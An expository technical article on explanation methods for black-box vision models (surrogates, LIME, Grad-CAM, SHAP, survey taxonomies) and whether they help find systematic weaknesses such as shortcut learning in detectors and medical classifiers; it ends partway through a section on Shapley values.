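# Explanation methods for black-box models and their use in finding systematic weaknesses of vision systems

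## Black-box models, explanations and systematic weaknesses

Computer vision systems make decisions about images, such as what a picture shows, which parts of it are road, or whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. Almost all current systems rely on deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and compute their outputs in a way that people cannot follow. Explanation methods are techniques for showing why a network gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general. A network with a good average score can still fail repeatedly on one recognisable kind of input, such as pedestrians in the dark. This is called a systematic weakness. Researchers often propose explanation methods as a way to find such weaknesses, but whether the methods do find them is an empirical question.

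### What vision models take in and put out

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole image. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier as a function that maps input features to labels. For an image, the features are the colour values of the pixels, and the labels might be "cat", "dog" and "horse". A neural network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. During training, the network's internal numbers, called weights, are adjusted until its outputs match labels supplied by people as closely as possible. Developers then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled images kept out of training.

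A semantic segmentation network also takes one image, but it labels every pixel. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced a standard dataset for this task, which contains street scenes from 50 cities and scores networks on 19 classes. Labelling and checking one image in full detail took more than an hour and a half on average. Because labelling takes this long, few datasets include any further information about what is in the images.

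An object detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each defined by four coordinates and accompanied by a set of class scores for its contents (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2023, *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*). Detectors are harder to judge than classifiers because a box can be roughly right. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. In an example from *VerifIoU* (2024), a paper on the robustness of detectors, a predicted box of area 6 and a true box of area 9 share an area of 1. Together they cover 6 + 9 − 1 = 14, so the IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07.

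Many benchmarks count an object as found when the IoU reaches 0.5. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box of the same size placed 10 pixels too far to the left shares 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels that the two boxes cover together. The IoU is 0.6, so the pedestrian counts as found. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the left, the IoU drops to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. The pedestrian then counts as missed, and the predicted box counts as a false alarm.

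Segmentation uses the same ratio, computed over pixels. For each class, testers divide the number of correctly labelled pixels by the sum of correctly labelled pixels, false alarms and misses, counted across the whole test set. Cordts and colleagues warned that this measure favours objects that fill a large part of the image. A network could miss many distant pedestrians of a few dozen pixels each with very little change in its score.

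### Why a network with open weights is still a black box

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a function a black box if it is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Deep networks tend to be black boxes in the second sense. Publishing a network's weights removes the secrecy but doesn't make the network comprehensible. Anyone with the weights can reproduce every output exactly and still be unable to explain it in terms such as "wheel" or "fur".

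In a linear model, each feature has one weight that holds for every input, so a single list of important features describes the whole model. In a non-linear model, the important features can differ from input to input, so no single list covers them all. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with classifiers that distinguish species of iris. The linear classifier used sepal width for every flower, while the non-linear one used mixtures of sepal width and sepal length that varied from flower to flower. The paper reports the same kind of variation in a deep network that recognises ships, where the wheelhouse mattered most in some photographs and the sails or the bow in others.

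Researchers therefore distinguish local from global explanations. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, for instance as a heatmap over the pixels of one image. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all, or at least many, of its inputs. Combining local explanations does not necessarily produce a global one. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the heatmaps for ships, the most important region was the centre of the image, presumably because photographers put ships there.

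### Slices and systematic weaknesses

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute or characteristic. Photographs taken at night form a slice, and so do chest X-rays of patients with a particular implant. To calculate a model's error rate on a slice, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) assigns each test sample 0 if the model handled it correctly and 1 if it did not. For a detector, each sample is one object, not a whole image. The slice's error rate is the average of these values over its samples, and the slice is a systematic weakness if that rate is well above the average for the whole dataset.

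Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 pedestrians and misses 500 of them. Of these pedestrians, 400 were filmed at night and are partly hidden by a parked car or another person.

| Pedestrians | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden at night | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| All others | 9,600 | 340 | 3.5% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The slice makes up 4% of the pedestrians and 32% of the misses. The overall miss rate of 5% doesn't reveal this, since a detector that missed one pedestrian in twenty under all conditions would have the same rate. The average is also a poor guide to progress. If the developers halved the misses among the other 9,600 pedestrians and did nothing for the slice, the overall rate would fall by a third, from 5% to 3.3%, but the detector would still miss just as many half-hidden pedestrians in the dark.

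Researchers choose how large a gap must be to count. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a slice with everything outside it, and in their experiments they required a difference of 10 percentage points in accuracy. The gap in the table is more than 36 points. The size of the slice matters too, because two misses among five pedestrians also make 40% but are very weak evidence.

Real detectors show gaps of this kind, though usually smaller ones. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities and computed separate miss rates according to which joints were hidden. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6% of all pedestrians when they discarded boxes with confidence below 0.25. Its miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for pedestrians whose right knee was hidden than for those whose right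 knee was visible. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 increased the overall miss rate to 10.8% and the gap to 12.6 points. The size of a weakness therefore depends partly on the confidence cut-off, which the network does not learn.

### Why a group of errors is not yet a diagnosis

If slices are judged by error rate alone, the worst slice in the example is the group of all 500 missed pedestrians, which has a miss rate of 100%. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that this group trivially satisfies the definition but only repeats the list of failures the tester already had. Membership depends on the outcome, so nobody can tell whether a new pedestrian belongs to the group until the detector has missed them.

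A useful slice needs a description that people can apply without looking at the result, such as "partly hidden at night". Engineers can collect more images that fit this description and check it against the operational design domain (ODD), the written statement of the conditions under which a system is meant to work. The description also has to be about as narrow as the fault. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians were filmed at night, and the detector handles the 1,600 in plain view as well as it handles everyone else. The slice "at night" then has a miss rate of about 11%. This signal is real but much weaker, and an engineer who acted on it would spend most of the effort on pedestrians the detector already finds.

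In practice, images rarely come with such descriptions. Images can't be sorted by whether a pedestrian is partly hidden, for example, unless someone has recorded it. Existing records may also describe the wrong attributes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), on medical imaging, notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information developers most readily have.

### Where weaknesses come from

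Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, traced weak slices in X-ray classifiers to four causes: few examples, poor labels, signs that are hard to see, and spurious correlation. Eyuboglu and colleagues build on that work but leave out the third cause, inputs that are inherently hard.

The most intuitive cause of a systematic weakness is having few training examples of a subgroup. One model for hip fractures found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13% of the cases. It did slightly worse on hard inputs, finding 90% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle. More data may help with subtle fractures, but only to a limited extent if the images contain little evidence of the fracture.

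Wrong labels teach a network errors and then cause the test to count those errors as correct. In a collection of limb X-rays sorted into "normal" and "abnormal", only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease carried the "abnormal" label that a radiologist would have given them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 for abnormalities overall but 0.76 for joint disease. Rarity alone is a poor predictor of failure, since joint disease was the most common of the three kinds of abnormality they tabulated, while the rarest, metal hardware in the body, reached 0.98 because it is easy to see.

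A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but not in general. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can do well at recognising cows by detecting grass. A model that relies on such a correlation to give correct answers shows Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Well-known cases include a classifier that used a copyright tag to identify horses and another that used snow to identify wolves.

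Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. In the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had one. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. It therefore did worse on the untreated patients, whose lives were at risk.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reviews evidence that even foundation models, large general-purpose networks trained on vast and varied data, rely on spurious features.

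Each of these causes needs a different fix, but the miss rate does not distinguish between them. In the pedestrian example, the detector may have missed 40% because the training set held few people half-hidden in the dark, or because annotators had overlooked many of them. There may also have been too little light for anyone to see them, or the detector may have learned to look for legs, which parked cars tend to cover.

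### How a test set can share the fault

Developers normally divide one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set, so both contain the same accidental patterns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed why this matters by training a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work on test images with the same layout, so the test score doesn't distinguish between them. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

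The same thing happens with natural images. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cows in both the training and test sets stand on grass. A classifier that relies only on grass finds 95% of the cows in the test set and none on a beach. The test set contains the five failures, so a careful search might find them. The chest drains were such a case, although a radiologist had to review the errors by eye to notice the pattern and then label the test cases by hand to measure it. If all 100 cows stand on grass, the classifier finds every one. The weak slice is then empty, so no analysis of errors on that test set can find it.

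Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that the datasets developers use to choose between models often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a flawed model keeps its high score throughout selection. Explanation methods are arguably most useful in this situation. For example, a heatmap that highlights the grass under a correctly classified cow suggests that the model may be relying on the background, which the error rate on those images cannot show.

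### From explanations to weaknesses

That warning is not enough to diagnose a systematic weakness, because the heatmap concerns only one output. A cue that matters in one image may matter little in most others, or may never lead to a mistake under the conditions in which the system will work. Gannamaneni and colleagues make the more general criticism that local methods yield only local explanations, while a systematic weakness is a global property. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, people often look for such weaknesses by going through heatmaps by hand, which is slow and can lead them to see the pattern they already suspected.

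Starting from the errors has the opposite problem, because it can identify a weakness clearly without explaining it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body that rates cars, tested automatic emergency braking in three cars at 25 miles per hour in the dark (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). Two of the cars did not slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, like those road workers wear. The third stopped in all but one of its trials across every type of clothing. The testers did not know why the two cars failed to slow, but they suspected that the moving strips had confounded the sensors.

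An explanation describes why a model produced an output, while a systematic weakness is a concentration of errors on certain kinds of input. The question is whether explanations of single outputs can help people find a describable group of failures and, once they have found one, establish its cause.

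## How surveys classify explanation methods

There are now so many explanation methods that researchers have written surveys of the surveys. Most surveys sort methods by what they explain and by how much access to the model they need. Later surveys have revised the classification by Guidotti and colleagues but kept much of it. The formal definitions in that classification show what researchers expect an explanation to achieve, which does not include finding errors.

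### Four problems

Guidotti and colleagues start with a classifier b, which takes an input x and returns one label, b(x). They also assume a dataset D of inputs with their correct labels. In slightly simplified notation, they define four problems:

- To explain the model is to find a procedure f that takes the black box and the dataset and returns a simple predictor, f(b, D) = s. This predictor must imitate b, and a function ε must be able to turn it into a set of explanations that people understand, ε(s) = E.
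- To explain an outcome is to find a predictor s that imitates b but that people need to understand only for one input. The explanation concerns that input alone: ε(b, s, x) = e.
- To inspect the black box is to produce a picture or text v that shows how the model works, or why it returns some predictions more readily than others: f(b, D) = v.
- To design a transparent model is to do without the black box. A learning procedure L takes only the dataset and returns a predictor c that people can understand, L(D) = c.

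The simple predictor s is a surrogate model, such as a decision tree trained to copy a neural network. What people learn from reading the tree applies to the network only to the extent that the two give the same answers. Inspection does not require a surrogate, and neither does a transparent model, because the model itself serves as the explanation.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate therefore has both an accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly, and a fidelity, the share to which it gives the same label as the black box. Suppose an engineer tries two simple rules as surrogates for a network that classifies photographs by whether they show a cow.

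| Photograph | Correct answer | Black box | Rule A: grass means cow | Rule B: patched hide means cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a lawn | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow in a meadow | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on a beach | cow | no cow | no cow | cow |
| Brown horse on grass | no cow | cow | cow | no cow |
| Brown horse in a stable | no cow | no cow | no cow | no cow |
| Sheep on grass | no cow | no cow | cow | no cow |
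| Accuracy | | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Fidelity | | | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Rule B detects cows more accurately than Rule A but is a worse explanation of the network. It classifies every photograph correctly, including the two that the network gets wrong, so it doesn't reveal the network's fault. Rule A misclassifies half the photographs, but it reproduces both of the network's mistakes and suggests a cause for them.

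High fidelity doesn't prove that the surrogate has found the right cause. If the engineer had only the images of the cow on the lawn, the cow in the meadow and the horse in the stable, both rules would have a fidelity of 100%. Fidelity measures only how often the surrogate's outputs match the model's, so it can't distinguish the two rules on a test set where cows always appear with grass.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) measured a similar gap on real models. One method it tested, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs near one input and uses the weights as the importance of each feature. On a table of income records, LIME's surrogates reached a fidelity of 0.977 for a boosted decision tree model. Bodria and colleagues then removed features in LIME's order of importance and checked whether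 those ranked higher affected the model more. The average correlation between importance and effect was only 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. SHAP, which divides credit among features by a formula from game theory, trains no surrogate, so they had to fit one to its scores. Its fidelity was lower, at 0.877, but its correlation was 0.36. A surrogate can evidently match a model's outputs closely and still be wrong about which features the model depends on.

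### Eight forms of explanation

Guidotti and colleagues also record which of eight forms each explanation takes, and they call this form the explanator. The most common are decision rules and decision trees. Of the 54 methods in the survey's main table, 15 explain with rules and 14 with trees. A tree is a branching series of tests on features, such as whether a person's income is above 30,000, and each path through it is an if-then rule.

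Feature importance (five methods) gives every feature a weight. A salient mask (five), which other authors call a saliency map, marks the part of an image or text that mattered most for an output. Sensitivity analysis (four) examines how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output. A partial dependence plot (five) graphs the output against one or a few features. Prototype selection (three) shows a typical example that resembles the input. Neuron activation (three) shows which units of a network respond to particular inputs.

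This list mixes the explanations people look at, such as trees, with ways of computing them, such as sensitivity analysis. A heatmap from a sensitivity analysis could go under either heading.

Trees and rules account for more than half of the methods, but none of these is for images alone. A rule is readable only if its features mean something to people, as in "income above 30,000" but not "pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.6". Guidotti and colleagues note more generally that a program has to turn an image into a long list of numbers before it can process it, and that simple models built on those numbers are no longer easy to understand.

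### Querying the model or using its internals

Some explanation methods only query the model, and others use its internals. Guidotti and colleagues call a method generalizable if it only sends inputs to the black box, records the predicted labels and trains a surrogate on them. Such a method works on any model, even if it was designed for only one kind. For example, Trepan, a 1996 method that trains a decision tree on labels from a neural network, could also explain other kinds of classifiers. It can query the network for as many labels as it needs, so even the lowest branches of the tree are based on plenty of data.

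Methods that are not generalizable rely on parts that only one kind of model has. For example, one method summarises a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, by grouping similar trees. It cannot be applied to a neural network, which has no trees.

Querying a model is harder with images than with tabular data, because changes too small for people to see can make a network give an image a completely different label. Guidotti and colleagues therefore warn that, in theory, explanation methods for images should not query the model with images altered entirely at random, though they note that some methods do.

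### What the 2018 table contains

The main table in the preprint of the survey has 54 entries, which divide up as follows.

| Problem | Tables of data | Images | Text | Any data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the model | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| Explaining an outcome | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Inspecting the black box | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Designing a transparent model | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
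| Total | 40 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 54 |

These counts apply only to the preprint. In the published version, Guidotti and colleagues cite additional work, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through a network's layers to the pixels.

Of the 22 global methods, which explain a whole model, 21 require tabular data; the exception, PALM, accepts any kind of data. Four of the six image methods are local, meaning they explain a single outcome. In 2018, anyone looking for systematic weaknesses in a vision system therefore had few methods that could explain the whole model.

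### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM are standard methods for explaining vision networks. Both use gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input or an internal value changes slightly, to produce a heatmap for one output on one image. Yet Guidotti and colleagues classify Grad-CAM under explaining an outcome and integrated gradients under inspection. This seems to be because they treat Grad-CAM's heatmap as a salient mask and integrated gradients as a sensitivity analysis, two explanators that they discuss in different chapters.

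The definitions don't justify separating the two methods. Both address why the network gave a particular output for a particular image, which is the question behind outcome explanation, so by that criterion both belong under outcomes. But the formal definition of outcome explanation also requires a surrogate that imitates the network. Neither method builds one, so by the formal definition both fit better under inspection.

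Other entries are just as hard to place. Guidotti and colleagues themselves describe one of the inspection methods as "an inspection for outcome explanation". TreeView, also classed as an inspection method, produces a surrogate decision tree. The transparent designs include a method that explains individual predictions of any black box. They also include one that reconstructs images from a network's internal representation, which has little to do with building a transparent classifier. It is useful to ask which of the four problems a method addresses, but its assigned category is a poor guide to what it does.

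### How later surveys differ

Bodria and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2018 survey, reorganised the methods by type of data and then by type of explanation. For images they distinguish saliency maps, concept attribution, prototypes and counterfactuals. Concept attribution scores how much a concept such as stripes contributes to a class such as zebra. A counterfactual is an image similar to the original that gets a different output. They also label each method as post-hoc or transparent, local or global, and agnostic (for any model) or specific (for one kind). Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM are now in the same group, as saliency maps that are post-hoc, local and specific.

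The labels are not always reliable, though. Bodria and colleagues call Trepan specific because its inventors tailored it to neural networks, whereas the 2018 survey counts it as generalizable because it only queries the model. Bodria and colleagues also label RISE, which hides random parts of an image and observes the output, as agnostic in their text but specific in their table, and TCAV, a concept method, as global in the text but local in the table. They label TCAV as agnostic in both places, even though it needs the network's internal activations.

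Much of this confusion arises because "agnostic" can refer either to the models a method was built for or to the access it needs. The second meaning is more useful to someone testing a vision system, since it determines whether they can run the method on a supplier's network when they can see only its outputs.

Bodria and colleagues also ran the methods side by side. On one test image, a photograph of ice hockey labeled "puck", LIME highlighted the ice, Grad-CAM the fans and RISE the player, while two other methods highlighted the stick. All five are post-hoc, local saliency methods, so methods in the same category can disagree.

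They then scored the heatmaps on 100 images per dataset with two tests. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good heatmap raises accuracy quickly and scores high. Deletion blacks out the most important pixels first, so a good heatmap scores low. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, but its deletion score of 0.044 was much worse than the 0.014 scored by both LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT. The best method depends on the test, and neither test measures whether a person looking at the heatmap would notice a fault.

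*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviewed more than 70 surveys and found most existing taxonomies shallow, confined to a subfield, or useful only for arranging chapters. The last criticism fits the separation of integrated gradients from Grad-CAM rather well. Schwalbe and Finzel describe the 2018 survey as covering model-agnostic methods for tabular data. "Tabular" is fair, since 40 of the 54 methods need tables, but Grad-CAM and many others use a model's internals and so are not model-agnostic.

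Their own taxonomy follows the steps of building an explanation system. It begins with the task and how interpretable the model already is, then covers the properties of the explanation method, including whether users can interact with it, and ends with evaluation. Some evaluation measures need no people, some rely on people's judgement, and the most demanding test people who use the explanations in the real application.

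Including the task makes the classification more useful for computer vision. The 2018 definitions assume one label per input, but a segmentation network labels every pixel, so someone has to choose which pixels' labels to explain. Schwalbe and Finzel list detection and segmentation as separate tasks and suggest a general way to adapt methods made for classifiers, which is to ask why the network predicted a particular class in a particular part of the image. Their example for detection is D-RISE, which dims parts of an image, as RISE does, but measures the effect on the detector's whole prediction for an object instead of on a single class score.

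*xAI-CV* (2025) divides explanation methods for computer vision into saliency maps, concept bottleneck models, prototype-based methods and hybrids. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "striped", and then computes the class from them. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) divides explanation methods into attribution, concept-based explanations, visual counterfactuals and natural-language justifications. Both lists include attribution methods, such as saliency maps, and concept-based methods, but the concept-based methods differ. A concept bottleneck model is transparent by design, while TCAV, an example in the work on counterfactuals, examines an ordinary network after training.

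### The main methods in one table

The families change from survey to survey, but the distinctions behind them are more stable. Bodria and colleagues, like Schwalbe and Finzel, keep the distinctions between local and global explanations, between transparent models and black boxes, and between methods that need a model's internals and methods that don't. The table below applies these distinctions to the methods that matter most for vision systems, with Trepan for comparison. All are post-hoc except the prototype network. Access refers to what a method uses, regardless of what it was designed for. For methods listed in the 2018 preprint, the last column gives the problem they are listed under.

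| Method | What it produces | Scope | Access | Problem in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trepan | Decision tree | Global | Outputs | Model |
| LIME | Weights for image regions | Local | Outputs | Outcome |
| RISE | Heatmap | Local | Outputs | – |
| D-RISE | Heatmap for one detected object | Local | Outputs | – |
| Integrated gradients | Heatmap | Local | Gradients | Inspection |
| Grad-CAM | Heatmap | Local | Gradients and activations | Outcome |
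| LRP | Heatmap | Local | Weights and activations | – |
| SpRAy | Groups of similar LRP heatmaps | Many inputs | Weights and activations | – |
| TCAV | Score for a named concept | One class | Gradients and activations | – |
| Counterfactual image | Altered image with a different output | Local | Depends on the method | – |
| Prototype network | Matching parts of training images | Local and global | Built into the model | – |

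SpRAy is the only method in the table that uses explanations of single outputs to find a pattern across many. Bodria and colleagues give it one sentence. They say more about GLocalX, which merges rules for single records into a small set of global rules, but it was designed for tabular data. The 2018 survey has no category for methods that combine local explanations.

### Finding faults as a purpose

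Guidotti and colleagues motivate their survey partly with faults in models, citing the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow and warning that companies may sell products whose models have learned from backgrounds or lighting. But finding faults is not one of their four problems. Their definitions require a surrogate to imitate the black box and an explanation to be understandable. The dataset D contains the correct labels, but no definition requires a method to find where the model's predictions differ from them. In the cow example, Rule A would explain the network equally well if the table had no column of correct answers, though without that column readers could not tell that the behaviour is a fault.

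PALM, which was designed for debugging, comes closest to the search for weaknesses. It divides the training data with a decision tree and fits a separate model to each part, so an engineer can trace a failed test case to the training examples responsible. The branches of the tree describe groups of inputs, much as slices do, but these descriptions are readable only if the features are readable.

Guidotti and colleagues also recommend looking at exceptions, such as inputs that satisfy an explanatory rule but have a different label. They think these can be more informative than the explanation itself, and they note that hardly anyone examines them.

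Bodria and colleagues mention revealing biases as a reason to want explanations, and they consider saliency maps useful only to experts checking a model's robustness. In one example that does diagnose an error, the network labelled a photograph "shower cap" instead of "mask", and the heatmaps consistently pointed to a straw hat in the background as the cause. Like any local explanation, this does not show whether hats in the background cause mistakes in general.

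Schwalbe and Finzel list debugging among the business reasons for explanations. They also cite a draft standard for road vehicles, ISO/TR 4804, that explicitly requires machine-learning components to be explainable. According to *xAI-CV*, research has moved from identifying which parts of an image a model uses to identifying which concepts it uses. Both concern the model's behaviour rather than its errors. Neither the 2018 classification nor that of Bodria and colleagues includes slice discovery, the automated search for groups of images on which a model fails.

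### Explaining black boxes or replacing them

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable from the start. She reasons that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would give the same output as the black box on every input, so nobody would need the black box. Any other surrogate is sometimes wrong about the black box. One with 90% fidelity, for example, gives a different output on one input in ten, and users may not know which inputs those are. Rudin also disputes the common assumption that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially where the data consist of meaningful features.

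Measurements by Bodria and colleagues give this argument some support. LIME's weights revealed little about which features mattered to the boosted trees, even though its surrogates had high fidelity. None of the four methods they compared on tabular data was particularly stable, so similar inputs could receive quite different explanations.

Rudin's advice is harder to follow for images, because pixels are not meaningful features. None of the 12 transparent designs in the 2018 table was made specifically to classify images, although one general method was tested by its inventors on handwritten digits. Bodria and colleagues list 21 methods for images and mark three as transparent. Only one of those three, the prototype network, is itself an image classifier.

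A prototype network, which Rudin helped to invent, learns a limited number of typical image parts during training. It classifies a new image by comparing the image's parts with these prototypes and adding up the weighted similarity scores. Bodria and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to the state of the art at the time, so transparency does not always reduce accuracy much. The method is only partly transparent, because the similarity scores come from a deep network. A user can see that two parts match, but not why their similarity score is high.

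The main reply to Rudin is that most deployed vision systems are ordinary deep networks, and the people who test them usually can't replace them. A carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector has to find that detector's weaknesses, even if a better design was possible. A transparent model would also need the same tests. For example, a prototype network might visibly match patches of grass, which would make the cause of its errors much easier to spot but would not show how often it fails.

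## Explanations obtained by querying the model

Methods that only query a model differ in what they change in the input and in how they turn the resulting scores into an explanation. Most methods for images hide parts of the picture, and their hardest problem is doing so without adding new content.

### Imitating the whole network with a tree

Trepan's decision tree is the classic global surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network on all its inputs. Craven and Shavlik describe the method in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. To make extra examples for a branch, Trepan draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions higher up the branch, and queries the network for a label. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split. A split can combine several conditions,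 such as "at least two of these three", which keeps the trees small.

On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the network was right in 84.5% of test cases. A conventional decision tree trained on the data alone was right in 71.0%, and Trepan's tree in 81.8%. Trepan's tree gave the same answer as the network in 94.1% of cases. On three other datasets this agreement, or fidelity, ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, with no more than 15 splits per tree.

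Trepan next expands the branch with the highest priority, which is the share of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. This is sensible for overall fidelity but bad for finding small slices. In the earlier example, half-hidden pedestrians at night made up 4% of the test set. If the tree disagreed with the network on half of them, their branch would have a priority of 0.02. A branch with 60% of the inputs and only 5% disagreement would have a priority of 0.03 and would be expanded first.

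Drawing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image separately at random produces coloured static, and the network's outputs on static reveal very little about how it handles street scenes. Methods for images therefore usually explain one image at a time and work with patches instead of pixels.

### LIME: a linear model around one image

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for any kind of input. For an image it has five steps:

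1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image and hide a random selection of patches in each. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which patches remain visible.
3. Query the model on every copy z and record its score f(z) for the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
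5. Fit a linear model g to the scores, with the patches as its features. Each patch's coefficient is its importance.

The objective is to find

ξ(x) = argmin over g of Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

The sum measures how badly the linear model approximates the network near the original image. The term Ω penalises complexity. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any model that uses more than K patches, so that people have only a few to look at. Finding the best K patches exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them approximately with the lasso and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

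Suppose a network scores how likely an image is to contain a pedestrian, and an engineer divides the image into the pedestrian's body and the zebra crossing underneath.

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Body only | 0.60 |
| Crossing only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If D² is the number of hidden regions, each hidden region shrinks a copy's weight by the same factor. When that factor is four, the best linear model has coefficients of 0.63 for the body and 0.28 for the crossing, plus a constant of −0.014. It predicts 0.896 for the full image, which is almost right, and −0.014 for the image with both regions hidden, where the network's score is 0.05. The fit is better near the original because copies with fewer hidden regions have more weight.

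The coefficient for the crossing suggests that the network may do worse on pedestrians who cross elsewhere. This hypothesis concerns a slice of the data, but LIME has tested it on only one image.

### How the choice of patches decides what LIME can find

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and budgets. Earlier research had found that networks trained on the same dataset often rely on identification codes printed on the pages, a spurious correlation that an explanation should expose. The paper compared two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with boxes drawn around the text and with plain grids.

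| Patches | Agreement between runs | Fit of the linear model (R²) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and one background patch | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between patch scores from repeated runs on the same image. The grid was the most stable, but text boxes did better on both insertion and deletion. Text boxes with a background patch had the best linear fit but the worst deletion score. LIME had the same mismatch between fidelity and feature ranking on income records.

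LIME with text boxes ranked the identification code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five patches in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. According to Telnoff and colleagues, SLIC tends to merge the small code with the background around it. They chose the 15 documents by the text-box result, so the comparison somewhat favors text boxes and leaves out any codes that only SLIC ranked highly. Even so, an analyst using SLIC's standard patches could have missed a known shortcut in most of these 15 documents.

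Some cues aren't confined to a patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of visible patches can explain. Darkness and fog also affect the whole image, so LIME may show which parts of a night scene a detector used, but not that the detector fails because it is night. A linear model also describes a network poorly if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the image being explained.

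### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's two coefficients add up to 0.91, although revealing both regions raises the network's score by only 0.85. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) traces such mismatches to LIME's weights, which its inventors chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee propose using the Shapley value from game theory instead. It treats the regions as players who join a game one after another and averages each player's contribution over all possible orders.

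If F is the set of all regions and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible, the value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

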